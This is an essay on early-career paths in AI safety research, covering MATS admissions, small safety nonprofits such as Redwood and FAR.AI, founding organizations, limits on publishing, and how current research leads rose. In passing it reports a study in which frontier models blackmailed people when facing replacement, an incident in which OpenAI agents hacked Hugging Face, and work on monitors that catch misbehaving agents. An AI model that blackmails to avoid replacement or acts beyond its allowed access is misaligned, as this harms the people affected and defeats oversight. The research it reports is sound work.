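Neither MATS nor Anthropic seems to have published a follow-up of the applicants it rejected. The closest substitute compares returning MATS applicants with first-time applicants. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* In the last stage for experimental research, the relative gap was smaller, at 25.9% to 14.6%.

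Returning applicants may have become better researchers, or they may just have learned how to fill in the form. People who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, so returning applicants may have been stronger all along. Knowing which cohort they had applied to before and how far they got would help separate these explanations, but MATS didn't record either. Still, the figures are a good reason for someone with new work to show to reapply, especially since the general application takes only an hour or two.

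The people on the waiting list would make a much better comparison group. Mentors thought well enough of those 63 or so people to rank them, and most probably missed out by a small margin. MATS could look up where they and the 120 people with offers were working two years later. With groups of this size, a gap of 20 percentage points in the share working on AI safety would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Combining three similar cohorts, which now takes only a year of admissions, would reduce that margin to about eight points. MATS would also need to record how many people on the waiting list had joined another fellowship.

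## How do juniors fare at small safety organizations?

A fellow who wants to stay in research often next looks for a job at a small nonprofit or startup. Jobs there tend to be broad, because a team of a dozen people can't have a specialist for every task. At FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, the work of scientists and engineers overlaps considerably, according to the job ad *Research Engineer*. Scientists there scope a research direction, build the experiments and write up the results, according to another ad, *Research Scientist*. PhD students do much the same work for much less pay.

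Juniors may also get serious responsibility early. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, one Redwood employee and one METR employee recently spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. A large company could give a job like that to a whole team and have a junior handle one piece of it. A small organization has fewer people to choose from, so a junior is more likely to get the job, perhaps before they are ready.

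Juniors also get more time with the people in charge. Redwood's chief executive and chief scientist both mentor fellows, according to *Redwood Research*, a MATS page for applicants.

The main drawback is that the organization may run short of money or change its plans. By early 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million in publicly known grants, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The FTX Future Fund had awarded it another $6.6 million, but Redwood never got the money because the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed. A nonprofit that loses its main funder may have to lay off much of its staff, and juniors usually have smaller savings and fewer contacts to fall back on.

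### Growing too fast: Redwood and Conjecture in 2023

In spring 2023, anonymous critics from the AI safety community published long assessments of Redwood and of Conjecture, a London startup. Both organizations had started in 2021 and hired quickly. The critics relied partly on confidential conversations, which outsiders can't check, but the organizations' replies help show which complaints were fair.

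Redwood's research team had peaked at 15 people and shrunk to 10, counting people on work trials. Around ten people had left, some in layoffs. The critics' main complaint was that Redwood had few senior machine learning researchers. Its most experienced researcher had spent four years at OpenAI before joining, which they compared to having just finished a PhD. They thought this lack of experience was partly to blame for two disruptive changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs.

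Redwood's first big project was adversarial training, which means finding inputs that make a model fail and training it on them. The team wanted a language model that would never write a passage in which someone gets hurt, and fell well short. The critics say the team could have predicted this by reading more of the literature, since other researchers had been failing at similar problems for almost a decade.

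Redwood then moved into mechanistic interpretability and temporarily brought in 30 to 50 juniors to work on it. The critics had heard that many of these projects failed in avoidable ways because of poor supervision. They also understood that Redwood planned to drop this line of research within about six months, so the juniors were learning methods that Redwood would soon stop using.

Some complaints were about how Redwood treated people. Work trials could last several months (four in one case), and people on trial found the constant evaluation stressful. One person wrote in the discussion that they had learned from an automated email that their short contract had ended early. After talking to Redwood, they attributed this to poor communication.

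Redwood's chief executive at the time agreed with much of this. He said Redwood's most important error was growing too quickly, which strained fairly inexperienced managers and gave some staff an unexpectedly bad time. Two people at Redwood's main funder had warned him about growing too quickly. He expected a smaller team to get better management and more chances to grow as researchers. But he rejected the claim that the adversarial training team hadn't understood the field, and said they had reviewed the literature and discussed the plan with experts.

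One of Redwood's outside advisors, a machine learning professor, also defended it. He pointed out that almost any ambitious project looks doomed after it fails. He considered Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, a stronger researcher than most people with machine learning PhDs, though weaker at running experiments. Some of the critics thought better of Shlegeris as a result. A short résumé doesn't always mean poor judgment, but a junior who needs help with experiments should check that somebody on the team is good at them, even if its leaders have good ideas.

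The temporary programs did help some juniors find work. A member of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, said that Redwood's training programs and wider network were its largest single source of hires. Three of its employees at the time had come from there. That is few compared with the dozens of people who took part, but participants could also have gone to other organizations.

Conjecture grew even faster, from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by 2023. The critics thought its leaders had too little research experience to be good mentors and were overextended by the hiring. They advised people who wanted to build skills to consider a PhD, a research assistant job or an engineering team at a big technology company. They also urged Conjecture to stop hiring juniors until it had a research direction worth expanding. Conjecture had already switched from interpretability to "cognitive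 emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps, and many of its interpretability researchers had left.

Conjecture's leaders called the assessment "a hit piece". They objected that it criticized strategies they had already given up and cited private conversations in too little detail for them to answer. They agreed that their research output had been weak and noted that they had already said so publicly. An outside commenter thought that advising people not to work somewhere required much stronger evidence. He also thought it was unfair to hold Conjecture's posts to the standard of conference papers when Conjecture had presented most of them as preliminary.

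The claim that Redwood grew too fast is the best supported, since Redwood itself accepts it. Growth quickly reduces the mentoring each junior gets. If an organization with four experienced researchers and four juniors hires eight more juniors, each experienced researcher has three to look after instead of one. If the organization then changes direction, the experienced researchers also have to learn a new area, and for a while they may know little more about it than the people they supervise.

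### FAR.AI: about to double

FAR.AI's plans look a bit like Redwood's in 2021. According to *Head of Engineering (Research)*, an undated job ad, FAR.AI has more than 40 staff, but only 15 are technical. They work in three research groups called pods, and FAR.AI wants 30 technical staff in five pods within 12 to 18 months. If it manages that, about half of its technical staff will be new. The advertised job would be a poor fit for people who want clearly defined bounds, because the organization "will change a lot".

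This expansion may well go better. FAR.AI had been publishing research for more than three years when it announced its plans, and it works on several topics at once, including deception, robustness and testing other developers' models. It starts with small investigations and expands only the promising ones. If one topic leads nowhere, a junior may be able to move to another pod, which was harder at Redwood when the whole team changed direction.

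FAR.AI is also trying to hire a manager before it hires everyone else. The head of engineering would spend about 90% of their time building and managing the team, including coaching the pod leads, and should have managed technical teams for at least three years. *Research Lead*, a separate ad, says that research leads mentor technical staff and still write code themselves. With three pods for 15 people, each lead would supervise about four others, which compares well with the 10 to 20 reports that Kidd described at OpenAI. With five pods for 30 people, each lead would still supervise only about five others, provided FAR.AI can find two more good leads.

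Funding seems less of a worry for FAR.AI than it was for Redwood. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal funders but not how much each promised. If most of the money comes from one of them, FAR.AI is less secure than the list suggests.

The same announcement includes plans to host at least 20 fellows and interns a year. FAR.AI doesn't seem to have announced a first cohort yet. If each person stayed for four months, about seven would be there at a time, or one or two for each of the five pods. That seems manageable, but they would arrive just as the pods were taking on many new employees.

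FAR.AI is currently hard for a complete beginner to get into. *Research Scientist* suggests a PhD or several years of research experience, although FAR.AI also welcomes unconventional backgrounds. Applicants take a 72-minute programming test and usually do a paid work trial of one to two weeks, much shorter than the longest trials at Redwood. The job pays $120,000 to $190,000 a year.

Research staff can work from almost anywhere, but a beginner would probably learn more in Berkeley. FAR.AI runs a shared office there with about 40 members from the wider safety community, and a remote employee would miss most of the informal advice.

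Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI and has a PhD from Berkeley, according to his staff profile. The organization reports more than 40 papers since it started in July 2022. There doesn't seem to be a public count for 2025 and 2026 alone, or a record of where its former junior staff work now.

### Redwood Research: smaller and more senior

Redwood now has a clearer direction than in 2023. AI control is one of its main research areas, and it advises companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic on risks from misaligned AI. In August 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR staff members published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood doesn't seem to publish a count of its papers, and a count would miss work like this investigation. A junior who may later apply for academic jobs should ask how much of their work would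 become papers.

Redwood doesn't seem to publish its headcount either, but MATS lists 11 Redwood staff as mentors, so the research team has at least that many people. Shlegeris is now chief executive. His predecessor, Nate Thomas, left to run Constellation, the research center behind the Astra fellowship, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, shows how far someone can rise at a small organization. He joined in December 2021 with a bachelor's degree, and Redwood has also listed him as an ordinary member of technical staff. Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt* gives his current title. He became a research lead without a PhD within five years, which is about as long as Gleave thinks it usually takes. But he stayed, while about ten of his colleagues had left by early 2023, and nobody seems to have published what became of them. He also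 had a background in software engineering and trading, so he may have needed less training than most juniors do.

Redwood Research lists no internship of its own on its careers page and refers people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra. This could work better than the 2022 programs because Redwood's staff only have to mentor, while MATS runs everything else. Redwood assigns projects to its fellows by default but is open to pitches.

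Some of Redwood's permanent jobs are open to people early in their careers. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* lists a technical position for people with as little as one year of experience, and an empirical research position, open at several levels of experience, that pays $350,000 to $850,000. The bottom of that range is nearly twice the top of FAR.AI's range for research scientists. A nonprofit that pays this much can attract people who would otherwise join an AI company. Juniors who get in will benefit from stronger colleagues, but the competition probably makes it harder for beginners to get in.

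### Are the mentors too junior?

Gleave and colleagues warned in 2024 that junior staff at small nonprofits may not mentor well, and they listed Redwood, Apollo, METR and ARC as examples of alignment nonprofits. The warning could also apply to parts of Gleave's own organization.

The warning is now only partly right about Redwood. Its mentors include the chief executive, the chief scientist and the leader of one of its research teams. Greenblatt had worked there for a little over two years at the start of 2024 and has now worked there for five. Another mentor recently graduated from MIT and did research in theoretical computer science before moving into safety. Fellows who work with Redwood could therefore get supervisors with very different levels of experience.

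A recent graduate can be a good mentor for some things. They remember what confused them, and they probably have more time than the chief executive to review a fellow's code. But they won't have seen many long projects succeed or fail, so they are less able to tell a junior which ideas to drop. Experience is also relative in a field this young. Redwood introduced AI control, so hardly anyone elsewhere can have worked on it for longer.

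None of this shows how good the mentoring is. Hours of contact and the quality of advice are harder to look up than seniority. MATS asks fellows about their mentors, so it could publish average ratings by the mentor's type of employer, which would show whether fellows with nonprofit mentors learn less than those with mentors from companies or universities.

Gleave and colleagues don't think applicants should rule out small organizations. They expect an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit to be better than a PhD in a low-ranked program where nobody works on safety. An applicant with an offer can learn a lot by asking who would check their experiments and how many projects that person has finished. They can also ask how many months of funding the organization has and what happened to junior staff the last time it dropped a project.

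### Founding an organization

Some juniors consider starting an organization instead of joining one. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that more people should start one, and that the safety community gives researchers too much status compared with people who build organizations. He admits to a conflict of interest, since he does this kind of work.

Kidd's main argument is that the field is growing too slowly. Applications to MATS were increasing 1.8-fold a year from would-be fellows and 2.2-fold from mentors, but the number of people working in research was increasing only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, and at 1.25-fold a year it would become only about six times larger. Even a tenfold increase would require growth of about 1.33-fold a year. He thinks new organizations and training programs are the way to close the gap,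 because a founder creates jobs for many other people.

Kidd also thinks the field puts off people who would be good at starting organizations. People who worry about AI catastrophes tend to be cautious and interested in theory, while founders need to take risks and persuade investors. He says funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations, which discourages people from starting them. Redwood's experience justifies some of the funders' caution, though, since its funder's staff saw the danger of premature growth before its chief executive did.

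New founders can get help from incubators, which typically offer some mix of money, advice and introductions. Kidd recommends several that understand AI safety, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures. Halcyon helped launch the interpretability startup Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, among others. Kidd says contacts matter a great deal, and doubts he could have expanded MATS without the people he met at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22.

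An incubator can introduce a founder to funders, but it may not have anyone who can judge the founder's research. Conjecture ran an incubator called Refine in 2022 to help new researchers develop their own alignment agendas. According to the 2023 critics, Refine doesn't seem to have met its goals, and the person who ran it moved on to other projects.

One commenter on Kidd's essay agrees that more people should start organizations but thinks they need good judgment about AI risk first. A business founder with a bad idea soon runs out of customers, but a safety organization can keep going for years without making anyone safer, as long as funders like it. The commenter expects that many young founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies, which probably makes things worse. He wants would-be founders to first write publicly about the problems or spend a substantial period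 with a mentor who has.

Kidd replies that he knows of only two startups from the safety community that sell such training data, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The commenter answers that the business has only recently become profitable, and offers to bet that there will be many more such startups within a year or two. They wrote this before MATS's winter 2026 program, so readers could soon check the commenter's prediction.

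Kidd and the commenter disagree less about research organizations than about training programs and other support organizations. Kidd thinks founders should test their ideas thoroughly on other people, and that someone who starts a research organization should often be leading research papers. Few people can do that straight after a fellowship. Kidd thinks people can run support organizations well without being researchers, but the commenter thinks MATS's biggest problem is the lack of strong researchers on its own staff.

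A more basic problem with founding early, for a junior who wants to become a research lead, is that founders get plenty of practice making decisions, but nobody has the job of telling them which research decisions were bad. Funders may give an opinion once or twice a year, when they consider an application, and often won't explain a rejection. Board members can help, but they see only what the founder shows them. Employees see more, but they may be even less experienced and have reasons not to criticize their boss. Hiring, fundraising and accounts also take up time the founder could have spent on research.

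A mentored program for founders could solve part of this. MATS now describes its purpose as training "researchers and founders", and its autumn 2026 fellowship was the first with a track for founding organizations and building the field, according to the MATS announcement. That fellowship was due to end on December 4, 2026, so there are no results yet. At two hours a week, the median for MATS fellows in winter 2023–24, ten weeks would give a founder about 20 hours with a mentor, a bit less than the 25 hours a year that Gleave considers the minimum for most people. The founder would then have to find another mentor.

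Kidd also suggests a smaller first step, which is to write a one-page pitch and send it around for criticism. A junior can do this while working for someone else. If experienced researchers keep finding the same flaw in the plan, the junior would probably do better to spend another year or two under a supervisor than to start an organization. If they like the plan, the junior could ask one of them to meet every other week for the first year, before hiring anyone who will need supervision too.

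## Where can a junior choose the question and publish the answer?

Founders can study whatever they can get funded. Juniors who work under someone else have less freedom. They may be free to choose the question, choose the method, publish the result or criticize their own institution, but some of these freedoms are easier to get than others. A PhD student may be free to choose a question but lack the computing power to answer it. An engineer at an AI company may have access to the best models but need permission to publish anything about them.

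The table compares typical arrangements. Individual advisors, managers and mentors vary a lot.

| Setting | Question | Method | Publishing | Criticizing the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD program | Often the student's own, unless a grant or advisor fixes it | Free choice, but little computing power and no view inside closed models | Expected, subject to peer review | Few formal limits, but students need their advisor's support |
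| Large AI company | Usually within the team's agenda | Best models and most computing power | Needs company approval | Contracts and confidentiality rules can restrict it |
| Fellowship | Usually within a mentor's area | Generous budget, mostly with open or publicly available models | Usually the goal | Few formal limits, but fellows need a reference |
| Small safety organization | Usually within the leaders' agenda | Depends on funding and on access from AI companies | Usual, but companies may want to review work that relies on their access | Can criticize AI companies, but may need their cooperation |

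### Choosing the question

PhD students probably have the most choice. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* contrasts their "near complete freedom" with jobs at organizations, where someone else sets the direction. It also suggests a PhD to people who constantly feel that every researcher they talk to is misguided. Some of them will be right, but others will be the overconfident novices Nanda warns about.

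In practice, PhD students often have less freedom than this. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that some professors hire a student for one project because they have a grant for it, and that others micromanage. Even with a more relaxed supervisor, a student probably won't pursue an idea the supervisor hates, however good it is. Supervisors also have to please grant committees, which pushes many researchers into fashionable areas.

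In the UK, according to one participant in the discussion of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, grant-funded PhD places depend almost entirely on the advisor's opinion, whereas the centers that train students in cohorts have their own selection criteria. A student funded by a center is probably less tied to one professor's project. Anyone with an offer can ask what would happen if they wanted to change topic in their second year.

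At AI companies and small organizations, leaders usually set the agenda, and juniors look for questions within it. On a team that plants hidden flaws in models, for example, a junior might choose which flaw to plant and which detection method to try, but not whether to work on something else.

Anthropic's fellowship has similar limits. Fellows choose and shape a project, but it has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. These are broad enough to include building agents that find security holes in blockchain contracts and showing that a model can transmit a preference for owls to a copy of itself through lists of numbers. But the program would be a poor fit for someone who thinks the priorities are wrong.

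MATS supports many research agendas and decides which ones fellows can join by choosing the mentors. Outside advisors rate mentor applicants, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose the project. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve advisors from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders scored the applicants, and at least three of them reviewed each application except one. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

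Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the committee has since grown to between 20 and 40 people. He said MATS still adds some mentors for diversity because the committee as a whole may be biased.

Fellows therefore depend on the tastes of a panel they may never meet. MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied in the 2024 round, and Kidd said the committee has tended to rate governance researchers low, although many of its members work on governance. Even so, no single field dominated the program under way when Kidd spoke. About 27% of the research was on testing models, 26% on interpretability, and 18% on oversight and control. A junior with an unusual idea needs only one accepted mentor who likes it, so the mentors added for diversity probably matter most to people with unpopular interests.

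### Which questions need the newest models?

Some experiments only involve sending prompts to a model, and anyone can pay to do that once the model is released. For others, researchers need the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to look inside it or retrain it. A few require training a very large model or testing one before its release, which is hard to do outside a frontier company.

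Kidd thinks researchers can do plenty of excellent interpretability work without a frontier model. Open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, whose weights anyone can download, are about as capable as frontier models were a little earlier. He thinks there is probably still plenty to learn even from GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, replied that GPT-2 doesn't show many of the behaviors that worry him most, such as deception and awareness of being tested. A junior studying one of these behaviors needs a model capable enough to show it, but an open model may be enough.

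Newer models matter more for research on oversight, according to Kidd. Some researchers study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and they can use each new frontier model to test whether the answer changes as the stronger model improves. Others have models debate each other to help a judge find the truth. Kidd said the first interesting debate experiments had to wait until models were good enough at debating.

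But a junior doesn't always need to work at a company to study its models. Anthropic's fellows put 16 frontier models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. A PhD student could run much the same test with ordinary paid access to the models.

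Kidd said computing power rarely limits MATS fellows either. In January 2026, each had a $12,000 budget and had to justify any spending with a specific project. Most spent far less. The former PhD student in Germany had a different experience, but MATS fellows have more money than many students. People also tend to propose projects that fit their budget, so the budget may have affected what fellows chose to study even if they didn't spend it all.

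Access to unreleased models is much less secure. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relays reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If a government institute can lose access, a small nonprofit can too, so a junior there would be unwise to plan two years of research that depends on that access.

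### Getting permission to publish

At a university, the student, the advisor and any coauthors normally decide when a paper is ready. Journals and conferences can reject it, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* compares their decisions to a random number generator, but the student can usually post it online anyway. The greater danger is that the pressure to publish affects which question the student chooses. According to the same essay, many academics first ask whether an idea would make a popular paper, not whether it would make AI safer.

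A company can block a paper altogether. In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers that DeepMind considers strategic now face a six-month embargo, according to the same story (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). One researcher could not imagine the company today releasing the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

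Researchers said DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. For safety research, this is the most worrying complaint. DeepMind replied that the changes make it clear early on what researchers can publish, which saves wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

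The first part of this reply is reasonable, since a junior would much rather learn that a topic is off limits in the first week than after six months. But ruling topics out early also lets the company's commercial interests influence which questions people start on. The number of papers DeepMind publishes doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders don't know how many it held back or what results they contained.

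Even a six-month publication delay can hurt a junior, though an established researcher with 20 earlier papers would hardly notice it. A junior who finishes their first paper in August couldn't show it to PhD programs with December deadlines, and another group might publish the same result first.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints about its economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays a Wired report. Gizmodo's account of the same report describes OpenAI as "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded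 the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had already left in October 2024, expecting to be able to publish more freely at a nonprofit. Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first person there to have problems over research they wanted to publish. Cunningham soon had a new job at METR, but a junior may find it harder to leave, because someone whose only project is still secret has little to show another employer.

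Companies do publish some results that make them look bad. In the blackmail study, for example, Anthropic's own models were among those that misbehaved, and Anthropic now uses the study to advertise the fellowship. An applicant can ask the team how long approval took for its last few papers, and whether the company has refused any in the past year.

Researchers outside the companies are sometimes still subject to company review. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information, as relayed in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Some of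 this control is legitimate, because an evaluator may see details of a model that would help a competitor or a hacker, but readers can't tell whether a cut removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

Fellows may run into the same problem through their mentors. A mentor who works at an AI company presumably needs its approval before putting their name on a paper, even if the fellow doesn't work there. Fellows would be sensible to ask about this before choosing a project, because a delay of a few months could outlast the fellowship.

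### Criticizing your own institution

Some employees in DeepMind's London office have contracts that forbid them to criticize Google even after they leave, according to a Washington Post investigation reported in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees. Google says it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Staff want it to remove the clause from existing contracts too.

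*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees discussed the clause. One told the Post that even if the company can't enforce it, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". That seems plausible, because a worried employee may stay silent to avoid a legal dispute that Google would never have started. A junior who joins now may be offered a better contract, but it is still worth reading before signing. Such terms can also appear when people leave, as they did when OpenAI earlier used equity to discourage criticism.

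A more serious dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers then published a letter about the firings and their concerns about AI.

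Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't explain exactly what the researchers had done.

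Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help a safety investigation. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly. A junior has even more reason to be careful, since they are less likely to know the limits. If their work involves outside evaluators, they should get written approval for what they share.

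MATS doesn't employ its fellows, and a third party pays their grants, so no employer can fire them for a critical post. But many hope for a job at their mentor's company, which may discourage criticism as much as a contract would. PhD students have a similar reason not to criticize their advisors, whose recommendation letters they will need for years.

### Does early freedom help?

The main argument for early freedom, and for a PhD, is that people develop research taste by testing their own ideas. A junior on someone else's project can still practice predicting results, but never has to decide when to give up on their own idea.

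The argument for starting on a senior researcher's project is that beginners make too many mistakes to learn much from testing their own ideas. Suppose a project succeeds only if the idea is good and the beginner carries it out properly, which they do half the time. They will then wrongly reject half of their good ideas. If only 20% of their ideas are good, 10% of their projects will succeed. If 60% of their mentor's ideas are good, working on those raises the success rate to 30%.

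A junior also learns more from failures on the mentor's projects. When the junior's own project fails, there is a 56% chance that they botched the experiment, barely more than the 50% they would have guessed beforehand. When the mentor's project fails, the chance is 71%, so it makes sense to check the experiment first. This advantage shrinks as the junior becomes more reliable. It is also smaller for quick experiments, because a junior who suspects a mistake can rerun them.

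The example supports Gleave and colleagues' recommendation that juniors work on someone else's project first and their own later. A fellow with only three months will usually learn more from working on a mentor's idea. But a junior who is still carrying out other people's ideas after three years at a company has gone too long without pursuing their own.

Research on academic mentoring gives this order some indirect support. Li and colleagues found that juniors who wrote a paper with a top scientist in their first three years did better later. Ma and colleagues found that the most successful students studied original topics instead of their mentors' topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. But the best students may simply be the most able to work independently, and neither study tested when a junior should start.

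Juniors may also become independent by combining the expertise of two mentors. Liénard and colleagues found that biomedical researchers were more likely to succeed if their graduate and postdoctoral mentors had different expertise and they combined the two in their own work. An alignment researcher could do something similar by moving from an interpretability fellowship to a team that works on AI control, and might then see questions that neither mentor would have thought of.

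## What paths did people take before they led research?

Today's research leads chose between these settings some years ago, and their careers show which routes can work. The table covers seven people with at least part of their route on public record who lead alignment or safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, FAR.AI or Redwood Research, or who led it at OpenAI until recently. For OpenAI, the table includes Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems until July 2026. OpenAI's safety teams have since reported to Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, but Heidecke's steps are easier to trace.

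Most of the times are upper limits because they end on the date a public source first describes the person as a leader.

| Leader | PhD | Early research posts | Fellowship | Time to leading a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | No | Two internships, then a small nonprofit | Summer program, twice | At most 5 years after first full-time post |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | Yes | Postdoc at Oxford, then DeepMind | Six-month postdoctoral fellowship | Unclear, but by 2023 |
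| Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind | Yes | DeepMind | None known | At most 5 years after PhD |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | No | Joined DeepMind as a contributor | None known | Probably under 4 years |
| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI (until 2026) | Unclear | OpenAI safety analyst | None known | 3 years after joining |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | Yes | Co-founded FAR.AI in 2022 | None known | Led from the start |
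| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | No | Redwood Research | None known | Under 5 years after joining |

Three of the seven people have a PhD, three don't, and it's unclear whether the other does. Seven people are too few for the proportions to mean much. A better comparison would fix a list of 15 or 20 organizations in advance and include every head of research, even those who had written little about themselves.

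### From a student paper to a team at Anthropic

Hubinger started research early and never did a doctorate. His CV, from about 2020, lists four summers of software internships at Ripple, Yelp and Google. As an undergraduate, he also interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical alignment work. (The CV gives the same months in 2017 for MIRI and Google, so one of the dates is probably wrong.) At MIRI he came up with the idea for a paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and organized a group to work on it. The paper came out in June 2019, a month after he graduated. It warns that training could produce a model that pursues a goal of its own that may differ from the one its developers trained it for.

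Evan Hubinger spent one summer as an intern at OpenAI under Paul Christiano and joined MIRI as a research fellow that November. About a year later, he had mentored three other people. By December 2024 he led Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, according to AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as leading alignment science there.

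Most beginners would do badly if they copied the first step, since Gleave and Nanda both expect novices to choose poor questions. But Hubinger had help from four coauthors, and then from a supervisor who was one of the best-known researchers in the field. He also got some structured training at the AI Summer Fellows Program in 2018 and 2019, before today's larger fellowships existed.

### A PhD that changed direction

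Shah did a PhD from 2014 to 2020, starting in program synthesis (getting computers to write programs automatically). In his fourth year he became convinced that safe AI was important and joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. So only the last two or three years of his PhD were about alignment. He then joined DeepMind, where he was head of AGI safety and alignment by December 2025, as Wiblin notes.

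This is close to the order that Gleave and colleagues recommend. But when Shah wanted to switch, his own university had a center for alignment research, an advantage most students lack. A student in a department without such a group would have had to change universities or find a mentor elsewhere.

Shah also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly roundup of new work. To write it, he had to read widely and decide what mattered, which is probably good training in research taste. Any junior researcher can do this in their spare time without a supervisor or computing power.

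### Taking over when someone leaves

Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to do research without managing anyone. According to Wiblin, Nanda took over the interpretability team when its leader stepped down. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda attributes his success to "mostly luck" and thinks he got into mechanistic interpretability at the right time.

He also did a lot to create opportunities. To get over his perfectionism, he once challenged himself to publish a blog post every day for a month, and the posts helped interest other people in the field. He posts unedited videos, up to three hours long, of himself reading well-known papers. By the time of the interview he had mentored about 50 people in four years, which gave him far more practice at judging other people's ideas than most PhD students or engineers get.

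Heidecke also moved up when a job became vacant. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems from Lilian Weng in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. So how soon someone becomes a leader depends on when other leaders leave as well as how quickly that person learns. An equally able junior employee whose team leader stayed could wait much longer or have to change employers.

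### Through a PhD and three companies

Leike took the most traditional route. He did a PhD in reinforcement learning theory at the Australian National University, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*, and a six-month postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then worked at DeepMind and joined OpenAI in 2021. According to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, he became co-leader of OpenAI's "superalignment" project in June 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2024. MATS's undated profile says he co-leads alignment science there, so he and Hubinger may share the job, or one may have succeeded the other.

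In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike, who was then at DeepMind, advised people who wanted to join him. He recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, at least one paper before applying for a PhD, and a supervisor with plenty of time. He also said that DeepMind wanted to hire people with a machine learning PhD "or equivalent experience".

Nanda, who didn't do a PhD, tells beginners to start with short experiments. This advice is sensible, but it mostly describes his own route. Research leaders know their own route in detail and can only guess how they would have done on another, so a junior researcher who asks only one of them for advice will probably hear an argument for that person's path.

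### Why the table can't pick the best path

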